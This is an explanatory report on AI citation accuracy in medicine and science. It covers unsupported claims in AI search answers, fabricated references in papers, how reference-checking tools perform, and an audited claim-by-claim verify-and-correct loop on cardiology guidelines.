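GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer systems still have the problem. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues tested the AI Overviews that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. In September 2026 they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check 12,175 of them against the linked pages. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no link. One overview, written for a parent whose child had bumped their head, included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the linked pages.

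An automated classifier judged 47.1% of the checkable statements supported. It was stricter than people, so the researchers compared it with human coders on 100 statements. The classifier accepted 51 of the 67 statements that the coders accepted (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 that they rejected (9.1%). If s is the true share of supported statements, the classifier should accept 0.761s + 0.091(1 − s) of all statements. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives s = 56.7%, the study's corrected estimate. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, mainly because the correction is based on only 100 statements.

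The result depends heavily on the questions and the judge. Agnoli and colleagues cite an audit of overviews on non-medical subjects in which only 11% of claims were unsupported, but it used simpler questions and a different model as the judge. HealthBench questions are also longer than typical searches, though the researchers' main conclusions held when they repeated their analysis with only short questions.

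References in longer texts can also point to the wrong article. Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology review articles with web search switched on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references had a problem, compared with 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. In 77% of these cases the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article, and only 0.6% were completely made up.

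The researchers propose catching these errors with Chain-of-Verification, a technique in which a language model writes checking questions about a text and answers them separately. They tried it on 270 references that experts had already judged. It flagged 60 of the 62 bad ones, including every reference that led to the wrong article, and raised about three false alarms. If someone corrected everything it flagged, the share of bad references in Claude's articles would fall from 29.2% to about 1%. But because the test included only 62 bad references, the true share it catches could be as low as 89%, which would leave about 3% of all references bad. The test also checked only whether the references were correct, not whether they supported the text.

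Medical guidelines make a more favourable test because the right source is known in advance. In *Verifiable by Construction*, fourteen models answered 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. One model selected the relevant guideline sections beforehand, and all fourteen answered from that selection without searching the web. Their instructions were to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A judge model then decided whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

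| | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation or by other text the model was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Nearly all the quotations that Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave supported part of the claim, and the typical fault was a detail in the claim that the quotation didn't include. Their low figures therefore don't mean that most of their claims were false. For example, Claude wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the starting week. Claude wrote more long sentences,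 which contain more such details, but it also scored below GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Most of the models improved somewhat when the researchers explicitly told them that quotations must cover every point of a claim.

The models did worse at updating a guideline, a task that involves finding and interpreting new studies. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini on drafting updates to advice on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Reviewers found 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. GPT took the wrong data from a study 15 times, and both models tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing". Gemini reported 23 study results and got 20 right, while GPT reported 26 and got 16 right.

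### How a correct sentence gets the wrong link

Some systems write a sentence from what the model learned in training, then search for a page on the same subject to cite as its source. The sentence may be correct, but the page may not contain the fact, because the model didn't use that page to write the sentence.

Google's overviews may work this way. If they depended on the linked pages, overviews with better-supported statements should be more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria and found no relation between support and accuracy (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without links received 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with links received 39.2%. But these results could also arise because the linked pages are out of date or depart from the medical consensus, or because Gemini reads the pages first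 and still relies mostly on its training. To find out, researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without search, which this study did not do.

A link can also go wrong when the model writes out the identifier. One answer audited for *OpenBioRQ* stated that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the PubMed number belonged to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines. PubMed numbers run roughly in sequence, so a wrong number usually leads to another real paper. This helps explain why checking that a reference exists catches so few errors here. Of 4,863 citations by three open models, only 0.7% led to no paper, while a judge model rated 15.9% of the real ones as not supporting the claim. A second judge model put this share at 10.6%.

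In other cases, the link points to the wrong passage even though the supporting evidence is nearby. The last column of the guideline table shows how common this is. For Claude Opus 5, a judge model found full support for another 48% of claims when it searched the rest of the text that Claude had received. On the web, the same mistake would be to cite a hospital's overview of a disease for a dose that is on its treatment page. SourceCheckup still counts the dose as supported if the answer links to the treatment page somewhere else. The share of GPT-4o's statements supported by their own link could therefore be lower than the 70% that Wu and colleagues measured, but not higher.

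A model may also have read only a paper's abstract, since many full texts are behind paywalls. Suppose the abstract reports that a drug reduced strokes, but the full paper shows that only patients over 75 benefited. A model that sees only the abstract will write the general claim, and a verifier that also reads only the abstract will pass it. A verifier may also reject a sound claim because it rests on a table that the abstract doesn't mention. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* read only titles and abstracts, so they could have made this mistake. But when a judge read the full text for a sample of 149 citations, it still found 16.1% unsupported, so the missing text probably doesn't explain most of the failures. It's less clear whether people would agree with the judge models. In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise rejected fewer citations than the models did, and medical experts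 haven't yet reviewed them.

### Unsuitable, outdated and retracted sources

A statement can match its source exactly and still mislead if the source is poor. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) argues that a health source must also suit the reader's situation, and that this depends on the source's date, the institution behind it, and the study's design and participants.

Seo and colleagues gave ten models with web search 11,200 real questions on 28 subjects, including medicine, and used a judge model to score the 761,495 citations in the answers. It rated 30.6% as misrepresenting the source and 27.1% as leading to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. For most models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in fields where bad advice does the most harm, such as health and finance, as in other fields.

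The models that represented their sources most faithfully were often not those that chose the best sources. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A verifier that only compares sentences with the cited pages would rate Claude Haiku far higher than GPT-5, although Claude Haiku often cited blogs. The study also checked for sources whose purpose conflicted with the question, such as advertising cited for a factual answer. Based on the published figures, about 53% of all citations failed at least one of the three tests. A verifier that checked only for misrepresentation would miss more than two-fifths of these.

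A retracted paper is the clearest case of a source that no longer deserves trust. Journals retract papers when their findings turn out to be unreliable, for example because of fraud or a serious error. The text usually stays online, so an AI answer that repeats the finding still matches its source. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, Hammer asked the tools to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, state whether it was retracted and explain why.

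When asked for an overview or a list of articles, Microsoft Copilot included a retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for 8. ChatGPT 5 did best across all five tasks, but got all of them right for only 8 of the 15 papers. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any paper. The scoring was strict, since calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong. The answers were also unstable. When Hammer asked every question twice, the rating of Consensus's answer changed for 19 of 75 questions.

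Software can catch retracted papers by looking each one up in a register such as the Retraction Watch database, which Hammer used to choose the papers. A reader who opens the journal's page will usually see a notice too. Outdated advice is harder to catch because the old document may carry no warning, and a later one may have replaced only part of it. For example, the four guidelines in *Verifiable by Construction* include one from 2019 on preventing cardiovascular disease and newer ones on blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026), which may have changed some of the 2019 recommendations.

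## Checking references against bibliographic databases

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the cited work exists, because a program can look the work up in a catalogue without understanding its content. In 2026 several groups ran such checks on scientific papers, some covering millions of references. People wrote most of these papers, with or without AI, but the studies still test the method well because the researchers checked many of the flagged references by hand.

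### From a line of text to a match

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, built a checker called CiteVerifier that works much like other checkers. It extracts each reference from the paper's PDF and separates the authors, title, venue and year. It normalises the title to ignore differences such as capitalisation, then searches for it in DBLP, a catalogue of computer science papers, then in Google Scholar and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model extracts the title again from the raw text and the search starts over.

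The search returns similar titles, so the checker needs a rule for when two titles are the same. CiteVerifier counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and converts this count into a similarity score. It accepts scores above 0.9, which allows roughly eight changes in an 80-character title. CiteVerifier compares only titles, while other checkers also compare authors and years, or look up the DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's record. People then search by hand for the references the program couldn't match.

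Asking a language model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for searching a database. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 the same 100 references, half of them invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, recognised all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. The researchers had switched on web search, though the service they used may not have activated each model's own search tool.

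### What the checks found

Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading AI and computer security conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking them up. Of these, 1,301 were real works that the program had failed to match, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739, or 29%, were invalid. The assistants could not trace 603 of the invalid references, and the other 136 had serious errors such as a wrong title. One wrong title, for a paper on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers, probably because the "cite" button on the website OpenReview supplied it.

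About 1% of the papers contained an invalid reference. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

To estimate how many invalid references CiteVerifier had missed, the team checked 400 that it had accepted and found no invalid ones. Even with that result, up to 0.75% of accepted references could be invalid, or about 16,000 of 2.2 million. The sample is therefore too small to tell whether CiteVerifier caught nearly all the invalid references or fewer than one in twenty.

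Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the overall rate of hallucinated references rather than judging each reference individually. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some references had failed to match a catalogue entry because of misread titles or gaps in the catalogues. The researchers treated this earlier rate as the checker's normal error and counted only the increase since then as hallucination. By August 2025 the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They projected a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

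This method estimates the rate of fake references but doesn't identify which ones are fake, and it assumes that the checker's normal error rate has stayed the same. To test the estimates, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share they judged hallucinated broadly agreed with the estimates. The study left out 18.2% of references because they had no title, according to Zhao, Wang and colleagues in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

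Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions. They estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing.

The counts depend heavily on what the checker compares. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker, a tool that also flags references with substantially wrong author lists. It found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. That would be about 22 papers, whereas Xu and colleagues, using CiteVerifier, found only 11 papers there with any invalid reference in six years. CiteVerifier must have missed many references with real titles and false authors, unless a large share of RefChecker's flags are false alarms.

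### How a 17% error rate became 0.14%

In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the main result of its first version, a preprint from January. The preprint had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models could not be traced to any document. İlter rechecked the data after a reader asked how this figure fitted the preprint's breakdown of errors. The corrected result is 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

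Most of the original errors arose when the program read references from PDFs, because text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces. If the space after a DOI was missing, the program included the next word in the DOI, and when the lookup failed, it recorded the DOI as invented. This explains 116 of the 154 citations that the first version labelled as broken links, and another 33 had incomplete DOIs. Titles without spaces also failed to match. Of the 939 citations that the program flagged, 208 didn't correspond to any reference in the papers, and some of these were probably pieces of tables and captions.

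None of the 939 were fabricated. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, which avoids the PDF problem. The new program also recorded a failed query as "not checked" instead of "not found", so a brief database outage could no longer make a real work look fake. The hand review is less solid, because İlter made the final judgements with help from Claude and no second person checked them.

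### Why most flags are false

As in the earlier worked example, even a careful checker raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review an AI-written review alongside the human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 of the AI reviews and checked their 1,356 citations with a tool from GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software. The tool marked 8 citations as "unsure" and 2 as "fake". The researchers found that all 8 unsure citations were correct, as was one of the "fake" ones, which cited a technical manual, a type of source the tool isn't designed to recognise. The other "fake" citation named a real paper but the wrong venue, so the ten flags led to one real error and no invented works.

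The table compares this result with the other checks. Its first row comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models to list references in various fields of computer science.

| | References checked | Flagged | Flags confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| References listed by models (Xu and colleagues) | 331,809 | 166,876 | 98% of a sample of 400 |
| Published papers (Xu and colleagues) | 2.2 million | 2,530 | 29% |
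| Survey papers, new audit (İlter) | 9,012 | 49 | 10% |
| AI-written reviews (Biswas and colleagues) | 1,356 | 10 | 10% |

The first two rows both come from CiteVerifier. Nearly all its flags were right when it checked references written by models, about half of which were invalid, but most were wrong when it checked published papers. The main reason is that invalid references were rare in the published papers. CiteVerifier raised a false alarm on only 0.08% of the valid references, but only 0.03% of all references were confirmed as invalid, so false alarms outnumbered real errors. The models also wrote their references in a fixed format, so CiteVerifier didn't have to extract them from PDFs, which it can misread. For at least half of a checker's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate can be no higher than about the share of references that are invalid times the share of those that it catches.

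A list of flagged references can be very useful even if most of the flags are false. CiteVerifier narrowed 2.2 million references to 2,530, which people could check in a month. Flags do harm when someone treats them as proof, for example by accusing an author of fraud.

Some tools flag too many sound references even for this purpose. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, and 33 of those references had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the bad ones. RefChecker's false-alarm rate must have been much lower in the audit by Russinovich and colleagues, who report hallucination rates that are usually below 1% of references. Their audit ignored errors in the venue or year and searched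 the web again for doubtful cases. False-alarm rates therefore depend on the documents, the settings and the definition of an error, so an organisation should measure them on its own material.

A checker can also keep false alarms low by flagging only the clearest cases. A *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers in PubMed Central counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title was in none of four databases. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%. But the audit left out references without identifiers and did not measure recall, as Practical Neurology points out. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had about 8,100 for August 2025 alone.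 If their estimate is roughly right, the audit missed most of the fabricated references.

The AAAI-26 result also suggests that search can largely prevent invented references. The conference's system ran on GPT-5 with a web search tool and instructions to cite only published work. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for lists of references, 51% of the references were invalid. But the tasks differed, and Biswas and colleagues report checking only the ten flagged citations by hand, so the other 1,346 could include fakes that the checking tool accepted.

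### Fake references that look real

Many fabricated references combine details of real works. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined suspicious references in papers on computing education and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. Thirteen appeared to be entirely invented, while the other 17 had a real title with at least some false authors. A checker that compares only titles would accept all 17.

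Comparing authors as well catches some of these but raises more false alarms. Denny and colleagues reviewed 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's database was wrong. For example, the database had turned the name Chesñevar into "Ches nevar". In the survey papers, İlter found 67 references with a known title but different authors, and only four were fabricated.

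A reference with a correct identifier can also be wrong. One survey cited a 2023 paper called *Self-Refine* with its correct arXiv number but an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checks only the number would find a real paper and accept the reference. Before the hand review, İlter's new program had classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works, and only the other five as possible fakes.

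Fake references are also getting into the databases. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of the work. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for an article on detecting tampered computer chips that the named journal never published. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues accepted such entries only if at least three papers had cited the work. A fake reference that three authors copy from one another would still pass. The number of entries for nonexistent publications has risen steeply since 2024.

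### What a structured database can settle

Even a perfect check that a reference exists would accept a real paper that doesn't support the claim, a common fault in the medical answers described earlier. *RefVerifier* (2026) therefore first looks up the reference in three databases, then downloads the full text and checks whether it supports the claim.

Databases of facts can also check claims themselves, but only against the facts they encode. A drug-interaction database, for example, lists pairs of drugs with the effect of combining them and usually a severity grade. A program can use it to check the claim that the antifungal fluconazole increases the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. The program first has to convert brand names into ingredient names, but the lookup is then exact, gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on information stored in a language model.

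An answer might tell a patient on warfarin that a single dose of fluconazole is safe if a clinic tests her blood a few days later. A drug interaction database's entry for the two drugs may not cover a single dose, her kidney function or the timing of the test. A program that checks only the pair of drugs will confirm that they interact and leave the advice unchecked. A missing entry is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that two drugs don't interact or that nobody has studied them together. Similarly, a paper missing from a bibliographic database may still be real.

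Most of what an AI system writes in medicine or government can't be looked up in a database. Zhao and colleagues note that the factual claims in a clinical note or a policy memo have no equivalent of a citation index. A checker has to find a relevant text and interpret it, and can make errors of search and judgement that a lookup avoids.

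## A verify-and-correct loop for cardiology guidelines, audited claim by claim

Clinical guidelines are among the few medical texts precise enough for checking an AI answer claim by claim. Those of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) consist largely of numerical thresholds and graded recommendations, so a claim about when to operate on a heart valve usually either agrees with the text or contradicts it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a verify-and-correct loop for four ESC guidelines, then audited by hand every claim it flagged on the first pass. Most studies of such loops treat the verifier's verdicts as correct, which hides the verifier's mistakes.

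### Where claim-by-claim checking comes from

The method began as a way to score models. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for short biographies, split each one into single facts and checked every fact against Wikipedia. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts.

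Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the process, and the best automated scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. But a total score can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. If a verifier wrongly passes ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others, the score is still correct. These errors hardly matter when ranking models, but they do matter in a correction loop, which acts on each verdict separately.

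SAFE, a 2024 system, checked long answers in a similar way with evidence from a search engine. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) added correction in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Their loop checks answers about cancer treatment against guidelines and rewrites the facts that fail, up to three times. Masimov and colleagues adopted this design for cardiology with one main change. Their model writes its first answer from memory instead of from retrieved passages, which are used only for checking.

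### How the cardiology loop works

The four guidelines cover heart valve disease (2025), atrial fibrillation (2024), diseases of the heart muscle (2023) and prevention (2021). Of the 160 questions, 100 describe a patient, based on published case reports, and 60 ask for specific facts. An experienced internist reviewed all 160 and corrected 40. The researchers also transcribed the guidelines' tables and figures by hand and checked the transcriptions against the originals, which avoids the PDF errors that spoiled İlter's first audit of references.

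GPT-5.4 answers each question in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those about the individual patient, which a guideline can't confirm. For each remaining claim, a search returns the five most similar guideline passages, and GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the refuted claims using GPT-4.1-mini's reasons, but leaves the unverifiable ones in the answer. GPT-4.1-mini splits and checks the new answer, and the cycle repeats until no claims are refuted or GPT-5.4 has corrected the answer three times.

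One error from the study shows how the verifier can miss a false claim. Pacemakers record bursts of fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, called atrial high-rate episodes, and the ESC guideline sets the threshold for them at 170 beats per minute. GPT-5.4 gave it as 175. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the claim with the retrieved passages and ruled it supported, so the number stayed in the answer. The verifier accepted the same mistake in a second answer, and the internist discovered it only when reviewing a sample of accepted claims.

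Masimov and colleagues ran all 160 questions three times with each of four search set-ups, producing 1,920 final answers. Their published rates imply that the verifier refuted something in only about a quarter of the first answers, roughly 490. The other three-quarters stayed exactly as GPT-5.4 had written them.

### Fewer than half of the flags were hallucinations

On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The audit sorted them into four classes.

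| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination (the claim contradicts the guideline) | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error (the claim agrees with the guideline) | 235 | 39% |
| Conflict with other sources (another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it) | 50 | 8% |
| Version mismatch (the claim follows a different edition of the guideline) | 37 | 6% |

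Precision was therefore 47% overall, ranging from 44.7% to 50.6% across search set-ups. These figures count a claim again each time the verifier flagged it in another run or set-up. The 606 flags covered only 160 different claims, of which 59 (37%) were true hallucinations.

Two decisions in the audit may have made the verifier look worse than it was. An answer that follows a superseded edition gives outdated advice, so flagging it is arguably right. If all the version mismatches counted as errors, precision would be 53%. The internist also confirmed the claims labelled as true hallucinations but did not review those labelled as verifier errors. GPT-5.4, used as a second verifier, also refuted 113 of the 235 claims labelled as verifier errors. If the audit was wrong about all 113, precision would be 66%, though the two models may have made the same mistake because they read the same passages.

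Most of the hallucinations were small deviations. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations, 25 had a wrong number and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Another 8 gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, 6 applied a rule to the wrong group of patients, and 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain. To judge such claims, the verifier has to notice one changed word or number and check that the passage concerns the same kind of patient.

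Real errors were also rare, which lowers precision even when a verifier raises few false alarms. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims on the first pass, so the 322 flags that weren't true hallucinations were only about 2% of the correct claims.

Requiring two models to agree removes some of the false alarms. GPT-5.4 confirmed 383 of the 606 flags, and 234 of those were true hallucinations, so precision would rise to 61%. But the loop would then miss 50 hallucinations that GPT-4.1-mini had caught. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers about pancreatic cancer, uses a similar rule, counting a claim as an error only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judge it incorrect. Such a rule makes more sense for scoring models than for protecting patients, who are worse off if a real error reaches them.

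A better verifier need not be expensive. In *Verifiable by Construction*, GPT-5 mini backed its claims with quotations about as well as GPT-5.4 did, fully supporting an average of 80% of its claims over three rounds. The older GPT-4.1 mini did far worse. Choosing quotations is a different task from judging claims, but both involve matching a claim to the exact wording of a guideline.

### Repeated runs and search settings

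In a single run, the verifier flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 hallucinations, depending on the search set-up. Over three runs, it flagged 71% to 80% at least once. With each set-up, more than half of the hallucinations it caught were flagged in only one of the three runs. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the loop three times where recall matters, which would cost about five cents per question at their prices.

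How much this would help depends on whether all three runs checked the same first answer, which the paper leaves unclear. The researchers describe that answer in one place as written once per question, and in another as shared by the four set-ups within a run, which suggests that each run began with a new answer. If all three runs checked the same answer, the verifier missed most of these hallucinations each time, and repeating the check would recover many of them. If the answers differed, GPT-5.4 may not have made the same mistake every time. The verifier's recall would then be better than 36% to 41%, but checking two other answers would do less to find the errors in the one that a doctor reads.

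The verifier probably contributes some of the instability. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4.1-mini which of two good answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.9% of its verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict. Choosing between two answers of similar quality is less clear-cut than checking a claim against a passage, so the rate may not apply to this loop.

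If three runs each caught 38% of the errors independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.62³, or 76%, which is close to the result. But the 59 hallucinations include only those that the verifier flagged at least once, in some run and set-up. The calculation leaves out any error that it missed every time, so the true recall is lower for both single and repeated runs. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence that repeated checks tend to miss the same errors.

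The search set-ups differed in how they divided the guidelines and where they searched. The first kept most tables whole, giving 525 passages. The second split them into single recommendations and rows, giving 1,035. The third searched these smaller passages only within the relevant guideline, and the fourth only within the relevant section.

| Search set-up | Flags | True hallucinations among them | Precision | Different hallucinations caught over three runs (of 59) |
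|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Smaller passages led to more correct flags but also more false ones, so precision hardly changed. Restricting the search to the right section gave the best results, probably because it excluded similar recommendations for other patients. The evidence for this is weak, since a difference of six percentage points could easily arise by chance with about 150 flags per set-up. The researchers could also tell the search where to look because they had written each question from known sections of a guideline, but a real system may not have that information.

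A claim that several set-ups flag is more likely to be wrong. When all four flagged a claim, it was a true hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did. A loop could use this agreement to decide which flags to act on, but it would have to run four searches.

### How a wrong flag leads to a wrong correction

Suppose a correct answer gives 50 mm as the threshold for operating on a widened aorta in patients with a certain genetic condition. The search returns a passage that gives 55 mm for other patients, and the verifier marks the claim as contradicting it. GPT-5.4 is then told to fix a correct claim. It can change the number to 55 mm, which makes the answer wrong, or replace it with something vague enough to pass. If it keeps the correct number, the verifier may refute the claim again.

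The audit found all of these outcomes when it traced the 59 distinct true hallucinations, and the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, through to the final answers.

| What happened to the claim | True hallucinations | Verifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened into a more defensible claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way, by rewriting | 4 | 15 |
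| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after three corrections | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

The loop corrected 38 of the 59 hallucinations, or 64%, and turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors, or 20%. Weakening a claim is safer, but the reader can lose information. Of the 18 different claims that conflicted only with other sources, the loop weakened 11, although they were medically defensible.

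When the loop ended, the final answers contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 27 were correct claims refuted by mistake and 49 were genuine errors. The genuine errors were 26 original hallucinations that the loop had failed to resolve, 17 errors (about a third) that correction had introduced, 3 version mismatches and 3 other new errors.

A more accurate verifier would prevent some of this damage. Masimov and colleagues count 44 claims that correction harmed, and GPT-5.4 would not have refuted 20 of them.

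Vladika and colleagues had accepted more false alarms to catch more errors. Adding four worked examples to the verifier's instructions raised its recall from 44% to 78% but lowered its precision from 95% to 61%. They considered this a good trade-off because the model could dismiss false alarms when rewriting the claims. In the cardiology loop, only 30 of the 75 wrongly refuted claims were clearly correct after the rewriting step, including 12 that were unchanged.

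The published version of the cancer study reports how many answers got worse, although Masimov and colleagues list harm from correction as something the study did not measure. The first row below comes from the questions the researchers used to tune their system, so the other three rows are a fairer test.

| Questions | Recall | Precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
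| Prostate cancer (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The loop improved more answers than it made worse in every set. The gain was largest on the real cases, where it improved 20 answers and made 3 worse. It still missed about half of the incorrect facts outside the tuning set. The 100% precision means little because the loop changed only seven of those 60 answers.

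These results were for GPT-4o, and other models performed differently on the tuning questions. The medical model OpenBioLLM 70B improved 4% of its answers and worsened 10%.

Revision is riskier still when the model can change the whole answer. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models that answered questions about company finances, then checked and revised their own drafts. One general round of revision recovered 8.1% of the required facts that a draft had missed or got wrong, and damaged 6.7% of those it had right. In one example, a draft had swapped two figures from a company report. The verifier confirmed that both appeared in the report but did not correct the swap.

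Such a revision helps on average only if more than 45% of the required facts are missing or wrong (6.7/(8.1 + 6.7), using the break-even calculation described earlier). Most drafts good enough to show to anyone fall below that threshold, so revising them would make them worse on average.

Guo and colleagues then built a more selective system. It estimates how much of a draft is wrong and starts a revision only if one seems worthwhile. It then points the model to a specific passage or calculation and limits what the model may change. This system recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones, which lowers the break-even point to about 13%. On one set of 135 questions, one of the models got 31.1% right in its unrevised drafts and 35.6% with the full system. Without the limit on changes, it got 27.4%.

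The cardiology loop falls between these two designs because it identifies the claims to fix but has GPT-5.4 rewrite the answer. It could instead delete refuted claims, which would avoid introducing new errors but would also remove any correct claims that were wrongly refuted.

### How many errors were left

Masimov and colleagues overstate the loop's benefits when they conclude that it reduced genuine errors to 1.7% of final answers and cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold.

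The tenfold reduction comes from comparing 284 hallucinated claims at the start with 32 final answers that contained a genuine error. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, so counting claims in both cases, the reduction is from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

The 1.7% is those 32 answers as a share of 1,920. It counts only errors in claims that the verifier still refuted at the end, so it excludes the wrong threshold of 175 beats per minute, which the verifier had accepted, and any wrong correction that the verifier later accepted.

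The study's data allow an estimate of the share of accepted claims that were wrong. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to judge 300 claims that the verifier had accepted, and it disputed 11. An internist then reviewed those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict. The internist found five errors, three among the 11 disputed claims (27.3%) and two among the other 89 (2.2%). Weighting each rate by its group's share of the 300 gives an estimated error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

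At this rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 452 errors, a projection that Masimov and colleagues also make. That is roughly one undetected error for every four of the 1,920 answers, with a confidence interval from one error per 20 answers to one per two. Some answers probably contained several errors, so the share of answers affected would be lower than these ratios.

Adding these errors to the ones that the verifier flagged gives a very different picture of the loop.

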